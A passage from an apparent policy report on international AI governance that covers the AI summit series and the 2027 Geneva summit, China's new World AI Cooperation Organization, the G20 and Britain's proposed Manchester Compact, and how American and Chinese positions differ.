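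Even a precise framework is worth little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to hire some. The summit participants appointed nobody to review the other signatories' compliance.

The commitments still influenced policy outside the series. The EU built on them in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues observe that lawmakers increasingly write such frameworks into reporting requirements. A summit can evidently start a norm that governments later enforce at home. Within the series, the signatories who published nothing faced no consequence besides bad publicity.

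### How the series runs

The AI summits began without an organisation behind them and still have none, whereas countries usually found an organisation by treaty first and its secretariat then organises the meetings. The summits have no founding document, membership list or permanent staff. Governments volunteer to host, and the others accept without a vote. The host also pays. Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the next summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Wyckoff, the former OECD director, thought a small international body would need roughly that much for a year.

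Some continuity has developed without any rule requiring it. Britain helped South Korea with the second summit, and India co-hosted the third before holding the fourth. But the series has kept little track of its decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), an update to the earlier memo, found that despite its growth, the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

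The series is strong on membership because it has repeatedly brought in both leading AI powers. Its legitimacy is more doubtful. The New Delhi summit attracted many more participants from poorer countries than earlier summits had, but a host that selects the guests can also leave people out. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asks future hosts to involve civil-society groups in designing the agenda instead of giving them last-day slots in distant rooms. The series has no technical capacity of its own and relies on the report's writers and the Network for expertise.

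### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Federal Office of Communications, 2026) sets out two priorities, prosperity through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge. She led CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, for a decade, so she has more experience running an international scientific organisation than most diplomats. Sponsors may contribute money but may not influence the agenda or political results.

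The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028 (Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, used the looser word "partner", according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. It is therefore unclear how much influence the Emirates will have, but working on Geneva should at least give them time to prepare. Parmelin wanted the summit to focus on international law and urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control AI governance.

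Some Swiss politicians want more than the official theme suggests. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, argues that the summit should lay an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, as countries have done for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants independent testing, carried out partly by a Swiss cybersecurity institute. Andrey (2026) reports in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion calling for similar ambition and enough money to achieve it, and that the government now supports the motion.

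### What more structure would change

Velasco and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for reform in January 2025 and kept most of it in their 2026 update. They would split each summit in two. A core group of governments would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies as observers, while a larger group discussed how AI can serve the public. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next and work with staff appointed by the host. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between summits.

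The standing team would mainly preserve knowledge from one summit to the next. It could keep a record of promises, chase companies that had not kept them and spare each host from learning the job again. Deciding where to base it is harder than funding it. The proposal itself warns that China may not trust a secretariat at the OECD, to which it does not belong, and the same objection applies to the British institute. Geneva would be more neutral. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that Swiss officials said at a workshop in May that they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's work.

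Velasco and colleagues suggest that regions take turns hosting the summit, with countries in each region competing for its turn. The core group would pick the winner two years ahead. The outgoing, current and next hosts would then plan together as a "troika", which would make abrupt changes of theme less likely. But only core members could bid, and the 16 possible members they name include no African or Latin American country. Switzerland, the next host, is not among them either, so the rule might have excluded it.

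A regular review of old promises would be the cheapest reform and probably the most useful. Participants in the May workshop wanted a public register that gives every commitment an owner and a deadline, with a check halfway between summits and some independent monitoring. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track commitments itself. An official review would put more pressure on companies, because they would have to explain a missing framework to the governments that regulate them or buy from them. Companies rushed to publish before the Paris summit, which suggests that they respond to a deadline and an audience.

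None of these reforms would give the series power over anyone, but Andrey's comparison with banking suggests how it might gain some influence over rules without a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, agrees on standards that have no legal force, and its members then write them into national rules. A summit could set up an equivalent committee of AI regulators. However, the Basel model works because supervisors already have power over banks at home, and few governments can yet order an AI company to do anything before it releases a model.

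### The price of starting afresh

The loose structure of the series has advantages. Heads of government come partly because the host has staked its reputation on the event and asks them personally, and company executives come because heads of government do. Velasco and colleagues worry that too many rules would weaken this attraction. Because no summit is bound by the last one, India could also write a completely different text after the Americans rejected the Paris statement, and win them back within a year. Under a fixed agenda, the Americans might not have attended another summit after Paris.

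But India won them back with a declaration that leaves out the risks the series was created to address. Each new host also wants its own achievements, and has little reason to spend its summit asking why companies broke promises they made to an earlier host. The summits are also getting further apart. Six months passed between the first two, and sixteen will pass between New Delhi and Geneva, even though AI is now advancing much faster. A body that is supposed to convene governments when a model becomes dangerous has to be able to meet before the next host is ready.

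The benefits of informality outweighed its drawbacks in 2023, when governments had no other place to discuss frontier AI with both the Americans and the Chinese. But the UN's Global Dialogue, which any country can attend, will meet in New York in May 2027, only weeks before the Geneva summit, so another large conference with a general declaration would add little. The Swiss could keep the public event, which attracts leaders, and use side meetings to settle who checks compliance with the Seoul commitments and who convenes ministers between summits. Since the series has no charter to amend, a willing group of governments could agree on both in Geneva, but it would need the Emirates to continue the work in 2028.

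## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. None of the four older forums has both a founding treaty and AI as its only subject. The Network and the summits have no founding treaty, the UN Panel rests on a General Assembly resolution, and GPAI depends on the OECD for its staff and legal standing. WAICO is therefore closer than any of them to the IAEA in legal form. But of its known members, only China has leading AI developers, and the organisation was still being prepared in late 2026.

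### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. The city was already the provisional choice for the headquarters, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

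President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and China stepped up its preparations in June 2026. But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to sign, and Russia sent a senior official from the presidential office. Guterres attended, and Xi announced the new organisation at the conference the next day.

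Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six used diplomats already posted to China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

### Who has signed

The fullest list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

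| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
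| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

According to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that the organization had 38 founding members. That was one more than before, but he did not name the new member.

Some of these countries also take part in the older forums. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI, though none of the 37 listed countries belongs to the OECD itself. Kenya is a member of the Network. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and all four endorsed the New Delhi text in 2026, as did Russia and Iran. Joining WAICO evidently does not require a government to leave other forums, and Kenya can now compare the benefits of belonging to WAICO and to the Network.

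SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. Several of the largest developing countries, including India, Nigeria and Egypt, had not signed by the end of July. India's absence is the most damaging for an organisation that aims to represent developing countries, because India is the most populous of them and hosted the previous AI summit.

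### What the agreement provides

The agreement sets up a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. It can also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Membership is open to any state, whereas GPAI requires a commitment to human rights and the approval of every existing member.

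The stated aims are broad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists international cooperation, global governance, and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The three working priorities that SESEC describes are more revealing:

- WAICO will build up countries' ability to use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
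- It will match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and encourage them to develop open-source software together.
- It will support the UN, including by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact.

The first two would mainly spread AI, and none of the three involves testing a model or investigating an accident. Of the six tasks of a central body, they mostly cover benefit-sharing. However, RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among the organization's main functions.

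Neither the Chinese ministry's announcement nor SESEC's summary covers voting or funding, which will largely determine how much control China has. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, whether it is China or a small state like Dominica. If it decides by majority, the other members could outvote China, though they would hesitate if China paid for most of the budget. A host government often pays a large share of a young organisation's costs, and many of WAICO's members are poor.

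Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system. That does not make it unusual or hostile to the UN. The IAEA is also an independent organisation with its own statute, and it reports to the UN under a formal agreement. WAICO could negotiate a similar agreement, but until it does, its promise to support the UN is only a statement of intent.

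### Not yet in operation

A signature usually signals that a government intends to join, and ratification makes the commitment binding. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement. The committee's one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published in full, contains no reservations.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement, so most of the 38 "founding members" had only signed it. Guo spoke of advancing the preparations and getting the organisation to operate as a real institution. By early December there was no public report that the agreement had entered into force or that the members had chosen a head.

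This progress is not unusually slow for a treaty four months after the first signatures. But it limits what we can conclude about WAICO, which so far has a seat, a plan and a list of supporters. A government facing an AI emergency in December 2026 could not have taken it to WAICO.

### Chinese expertise and the training pledge

China has plenty of AI expertise that WAICO could draw on. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and it had more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Some of the relevant safety research takes place in Shanghai. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI.

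The Chinese government also has more power over its developers than Britain has over the companies whose models it tests. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, although its reviews focus heavily on forbidden content. If Beijing wanted WAICO's staff to examine a Chinese model before release, it could probably order the developer to cooperate.

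But this capacity belongs to China, just as the Network's belongs mostly to Britain and the United States. WAICO would need its own testers, or testers on loan from several members, before other governments could treat its findings as independent. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. Even Kenya, which has an AI safety institute, would need outside computing power, and China is the obvious supplier within WAICO.

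At the conference in July, Xi made a more specific pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, and the use of Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

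China made these pledges itself and could keep them without WAICO. They are also modest. A thousand places a year would come to about 27 for each of the other 37 signatories, and fewer if China includes developing countries that have not signed. That could still help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would add very little to a country's ability to test frontier AI unless China reserved some places for evaluators and gave them models to work on.

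### A service to poorer countries or a Chinese instrument

Xi described WAICO as a way to answer the call of the Global South. Its membership partly supports that description, since thirteen African countries signed in July, while the Network and GPAI have one African member each. Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said it could become a leading international institution.

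Guterres welcomed the organisation warmly, but he linked it to a Chinese initiative and did not propose it as a central body. His remark about a handful of countries could also apply to an organisation in which one member had most of the money and expertise.

Critics see WAICO as a way to extend Chinese influence. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, notes that China plans to offer the training through forums that it leads or in which it is a key member. China also demands that AI stay under human control, which the paper argues effectively means, in China, control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A foreign government could share the fear of losing control of AI and still not want that definition of control in an international standard.

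Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service expects China to use access to its AI to embed its own approach to regulation in other countries without direct political pressure. Ukraine is not a neutral observer, since Russia is a founding member. But the agency also thinks membership will make Russia more dependent on Chinese technology, which fits less well with the view of WAICO as a united bloc.

SESEC and academics cited in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* both compare WAICO with the Belt and Road, China's programme of loans and construction projects abroad. The academics are partly concerned about rivalry with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect supplies of chips and computing equipment. The United States has also been gathering support for a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, which 35 countries endorsed in June 2026. If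 both powers make their help conditional on loyalty, countries such as Kenya and Brazil may find it harder to belong to initiatives led by both.

China might exert its influence more inside the UN than outside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing in May before the signing, expected China to use WAICO to form a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. That would be ordinary diplomacy, and the EU does much the same. WAICO could then affect global AI rules without adopting any itself.

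The two readings are compatible. China can gain influence by training officials who badly need the training, and their governments may think this a fair exchange. It is less clear whether the other members will be able to steer the organisation. A commentary published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, described China's bid for leadership in AI governance as more aspirational than impactful so far, so there is little past behaviour to judge by.

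The first appointments and budgets will provide some evidence, though not proof, of whether China runs the organisation it started. A Chinese head and a budget paid mostly by China would suggest that it does, while a head from another country, open recruitment and dues from many members would suggest that it does not.

WAICO's work for its members will be better evidence of whether it is independent of Beijing. Its trainers could teach officials to compare and test models from any country, or only to use Chinese ones. When it harmonises standards, it could start from those of the existing international standards bodies or from Chinese national standards. The most convincing sign of independence would be a decision that Beijing disliked, such as publishing a report on a serious failure in a Chinese model. Members' votes at the UN are harder to interpret because many of them agreed with China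 before WAICO existed. A researcher would need to show that members moved closer to China after joining and that similar non-members did not.

### Standards, inspections and Western members

WAICO could probably set standards without changing its agreement. Harmonising standards is already among its functions, and the Council can set up a working group to draft them. The standards could spread even if governments did not make them binding. If a ministry buys a Chinese system, trains its staff on it and connects other software to it, it becomes convenient to follow the supplier's technical standards. This would work best for practical matters such as data formats. A standard for frontier AI, such as the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, would have little influence on American companies that had no part in writing it.

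Verification would be a much bigger change. The IAEA also spent its early years largely promoting nuclear technology, but its statute authorised safeguards from the start. The functions that SESEC and RCC describe for WAICO include nothing comparable, and SESEC's summary emphasises respect for national sovereignty. Members would therefore probably need an amendment or a separate protocol before anyone could inspect a laboratory. Since nearly all the relevant laboratories are Chinese, China would have to open its companies to inspectors from its partners.

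That would require China to give up a lot, with no American concession in return. But if China agreed, WAICO could examine Chinese frontier models, which neither the Network nor the OECD can do. It would still lack access to American models, which an OECD inspectorate could examine. In theory, the two organisations could each inspect their own side's companies by a common method and exchange the results, but each side would still have to trust inspectors chosen by the other.

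The admission rules do not exclude Western countries, and Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, was among the first to sign. The CEIAS commentary describes this as a "wake-up call" for Europe and urges governments to watch which countries sign next. Georgia, another EU candidate, signed two weeks later.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a closer precedent for Western membership. China proposed the bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Britain, France and Germany joined as founding members despite American objections. They had a financial motive, and joining early let them help write the rules. China nevertheless kept more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions. In 2023 Canada froze its ties with the bank after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that the Communist Party dominated it, which the bank denied.

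Western governments have less to gain from WAICO. They do not need its training, most of them distrust Chinese technology in public systems, and they missed the drafting of the agreement. Observer status would suit them better than membership because it would let them see how the Council works without endorsing it. The Council would have to agree. China would have a reason to do so because a few Western observers would help answer the charge that WAICO is a bloc.

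## The G20 and Britain's plan for 2027

WAICO includes China but not the United States, and a body hosted by the OECD would attract the United States more easily than China. The G20 already includes both countries. Finance ministers and central bankers from large economies founded the group in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government began meeting in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union.

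The G20 includes most of the states that matter for frontier AI, among them India, Japan, France and South Korea. It also includes eight of the Network's ten members and five of the countries that signed the WAICO agreement in July (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are probably the most important AI countries outside the G20. Most poorer countries have no seat of their own, although the African Union represents its members.

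The G20 has no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year, sets the agenda, supplies the staff and hosts the meetings, so priorities can change abruptly, as they do at the AI summits. Senior officials known as sherpas negotiate the leaders' final text. The United States held the presidency in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*. The guest list is supposed to be more stable than the priorities, but President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the next summit.

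### The American request

Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said the American position was that members should create no new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that Washington was trying to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, rather than offering rules it preferred. For supporters of a central body, this is worse than a demand for weak rules, because a weak institution can grow stronger later, as the IAEA did.

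The Americans also wanted other governments to regulate less at home. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範*, which relays Reuters, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, urged countries to adopt a set of "Carolina Principles". It adds that the American aims largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk took part by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

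The ministers ended the meeting by agreeing on a statement that warned against excessively strict rules for new technologies such as AI, RYT9 reported in *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said it reflected the members' commitment to investment, growth and innovation. The warning does not rule out new institutions, so the Americans may have won only the easier half of what they wanted. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan notes that governments cite its language when they act at home, so a minister who opposes an AI law could now quote the statement.

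The American position may also be less settled than it looked in Chapel Hill. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was divided over AI policy while asking the world to follow its lead.

### No Miami text yet

As of 5 December 2026, G20 leaders had not yet met under the American presidency, so they had not agreed a text on AI under it, and nobody outside the talks could be sure they would. Their summit is due to be held near Miami on 14 and 15 December (Волков (2026), in *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*), after a last round of talks between sherpas from the 10th to the 12th (Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026)).

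On 4 December, negotiators still disagreed about several sections of the draft declaration, according to РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). The dispute that has leaked is about trade. *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026), an article in the newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that the United States wanted new trade rules that would in effect legitimise Trump's tariffs, and that other members objected. Both accounts come from Russian media and present Russia as seeking a compromise, so they may be incomplete.

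AI may get little of the leaders' time in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources in July who said that the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for talks between Trump and Xi. The summit matters to Britain mainly because Britain takes over the G20 presidency there. If the leaders repeated the American request in their declaration, Britain would start its year with a G20 text, accepted by its own prime minister, that opposed new AI bodies.

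### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, first described his plan in September. He told reporters that Britain could act as an "honest broker" on AI because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of UK AISI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

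He went much further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Britain would use its presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The government's own text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

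- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acted because of a letter from UK AISI about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read this passage to the committee in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He added that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

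The second and third guardrails are closest to a central body's work. Governments could define quick incident reporting and write it into law fairly soon, and it would give the OECD's monitor information it cannot get from newspapers. Independent checks would go further than the Hiroshima reports, which nobody verifies. Burnham told the MPs that the experts might even work inside the laboratories, but he has not settled who they would be. A compact would change little for the American and British institutes if each country could choose its own testers. Letting foreign testers into a laboratory would make it the most intrusive AI agreement so far.

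The first guardrail, keeping AI under control, is different because nobody yet knows how to deliver it. UK AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). To honour this guardrail, governments would need a rule for what happens when a developer cannot demonstrate control. The published guardrails do not include such a rule, although the companies' promises in Seoul did, at least in writing.

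UK AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, so that governments could discuss them there. The leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That is almost a year away and comes after the UN's Global Dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June, so British negotiators could test their wording at both. A year is not much time to reach a G20 agreement, but AI could change a lot in that time if the institute's warning about its pace is right.

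The compact is still only a proposal that Burnham wants other governments to support, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out. The compact names no institution to carry it out. Only UK AISI has a defined role, which is to draft standards, evaluate models for companies that want it, and share its expertise with other countries. The September call raised the idea of a new institution, but Britain had not signed it at publication. Burnham may be leaving the institution out on purpose. If national institutes carried out the compact, it would not break the American rule against new bodies, and Trump could sign it without reversing his position.

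The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This weakens its position, because it will be asking other countries to support independent checks that its own institute cannot require. A British law would not reach most American or Chinese laboratories, but it could open Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, to inspection, which would make Britain more persuasive.

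### Doubts about Washington and Beijing

Burnham acknowledged in an interview with *The Economist* that it would be difficult to devise controls that both the United States and China would accept, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency. Writing for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs American and Chinese support.

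An earlier paper from Chatham House (2026), published in March, was less hopeful. It attributed the failure of AI governance to the economics and politics of AI, not to a lack of foresight. It called coordination "close to impossible" because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and it recommended that governments prepare to act after an AI crisis. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Britain treats 2027 partly as preparation for such a crisis. Even if the leaders agree on very little in Manchester, a finished draft on incident reporting would be useful if a disaster changed their minds.

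In Washington, the problem is partly Trump, who has accepted that AI carries some risks but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", as Stanciuc recounts. Burnham has adapted his language to this, describing his four points to the MPs as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and crediting the word to Trump. He has also promised the president a measured approach.

Chinese officials may well see standards drafted at UK AISI as Western, because the institute's main partners are American. That would weaken Britain's claim to be an honest broker, which depends heavily on the institute. Britain has already brought China to Bletchley Park, and it could reduce the problem by inviting Chinese experts to help write the standards before the wording is fixed.

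Politico, as cited in ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), names disagreements within the British government and a tight schedule as further obstacles. Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. ENIKOS calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests some members might go ahead without the others.

The G20 normally works by consensus. But when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration without it, though Argentina declined to endorse the text. Britain could try the same with a compact that most members support. Such a compact would be of limited use, because most of the models that the independent experts would need to check are American or Chinese.

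### What the G20 could give to someone else

On paper, the G20 has plenty of room to expand its mandate. Its leaders can endorse principles within a single meeting, as they did in 2019 with AI principles drawn from the OECD's. They can also meet quickly, as they did for their first summit, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, and for a special video meeting in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the forums that include both the United States and China, the G20 is probably the best suited to holding emergency meetings. But the country holding the presidency largely decides whether to call one, and few people would have expected the United States, the 2026 host, to do so over a dangerous American model.

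The G20 would find it harder to run anything between meetings, because it has no staff to test a model, keep a register of incidents or notice that a government has stopped complying. The British officials who organise the work in 2027 will hand over to South Korea for 2028. That should help, since South Korea co-hosted the second AI summit and has an institute in the Network, but later presidencies may care less about AI.

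G20 leaders have solved this problem before, at a summit Britain chaired, by giving the work to another organisation. ENIKOS reports that Burnham wants to follow the model of Gordon Brown, who gathered the leaders after the 2008 crisis to strengthen financial regulation. At the London summit in April 2009, the leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of regulators mostly from rich countries, into the Financial Stability Board. They gave it a wider mandate and admitted the remaining G20 countries, including China and India. The board has a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its standards are not legally binding, but members agree to peer reviews of how well they apply them.

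This is the closest precedent for turning an existing forum into a nucleus, and it took only months. An AI version could start from the Network. The leaders would invite the remaining G20 members to join, as they did with the regulators in 2009, and would ask the enlarged group to draft standards and report to them each year. British diplomats could argue that this creates no new body because the Network already exists, although the White House might not find that persuasive.

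The conditions in 2009 were much better, though. The crisis had already happened, and the American government wanted stronger coordination. The regulators also had the legal power at home that most AI safety institutes lack, and the new board had a host ready. The board now deals with AI as well. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, as Stan reports.

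## Whether any body can satisfy both Washington and Beijing

Burnham's compact needs American and Chinese support, as would any central body with the power to verify. The table shows where the two governments stood in each of the six forums in early December 2026.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Member and first chair; sat out the July 2025 tests | Not a member |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | UN member; voted against the Panel's appointment | UN member; supports a central UN role |
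| OECD and GPAI | Member | Not a member |
| Summit series | Attended all four; refused to sign in Paris | Attended all four; did not sign in Seoul |
| WAICO | Not a member | Proposer, host and first to ratify |
| G20 | Member; opposed new AI bodies as 2026 president | Member |

The United States and China both take part in the UN, the G20 and the summits, where they can discuss AI without making concessions. Each does its practical work on AI with partners it finds comfortable. Only the United States is in the Network and GPAI, and only China is in WAICO. The forums they share cannot compel developers to do anything, and giving one of them real powers might drive one of the two countries out.

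### What American officials reject

The United States gave the fullest statement of its position at the New Delhi summit in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that the administration had said so many times.

Part of his objection is to centralisation. He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that bureaucracies would hinder adoption. He advised other countries not to join international efforts that were symbolic or sacrificed their self-determination.

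Kratsios also complained that too many of these forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not want AI to go the way of nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that people had abandoned for decades. Many supporters of a central body draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history and want an IAEA for AI.

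However, Kratsios said that policies to safeguard the public are necessary to earn people's trust, and he wanted a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property. He objected to international authority over AI and to forums organised around its dangers. That objection doesn't obviously extend to technical cooperation on measurement, which is consistent with the American institute staying in the Network.

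On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News agencies disagree about what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), in Turkish, has "globalist regulation" instead. The Turkish wording would match Kratsios's speech, while IANS's would also cover strict national laws. In both versions Trump said that the United States would not allow such regulation to happen, which sounds like a promise to obstruct a central body rather than merely stay out of it.

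### The formats Washington prefers

Kratsios also described what the United States would like instead. He announced a company-led initiative to develop standards for AI agents. He also promoted an export programme that offers other countries American AI technology and includes a role for their own companies. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers.

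The export programme would share AI's benefits, one of the six tasks of a central body. But the United States would do it country by country, through American suppliers. The programme also competes directly with what WAICO plans to offer poorer countries.

American officials also like coalitions of countries that matter to the supply of chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in December 2025. In June 2026 the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme requires deciding which countries to trust, and China is unlikely to be among the first the G7 chooses.

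Such a coalition appeals to the United States, which helps choose the partners, has something they want, and faces no large assembly that can outvote it. A central body that grew out of the coalition would probably have good access to American models, since membership is based entirely on trust. But Chinese officials would see it as a bloc formed against them and would have little reason to accept its standards.

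### What Chinese officials ask for

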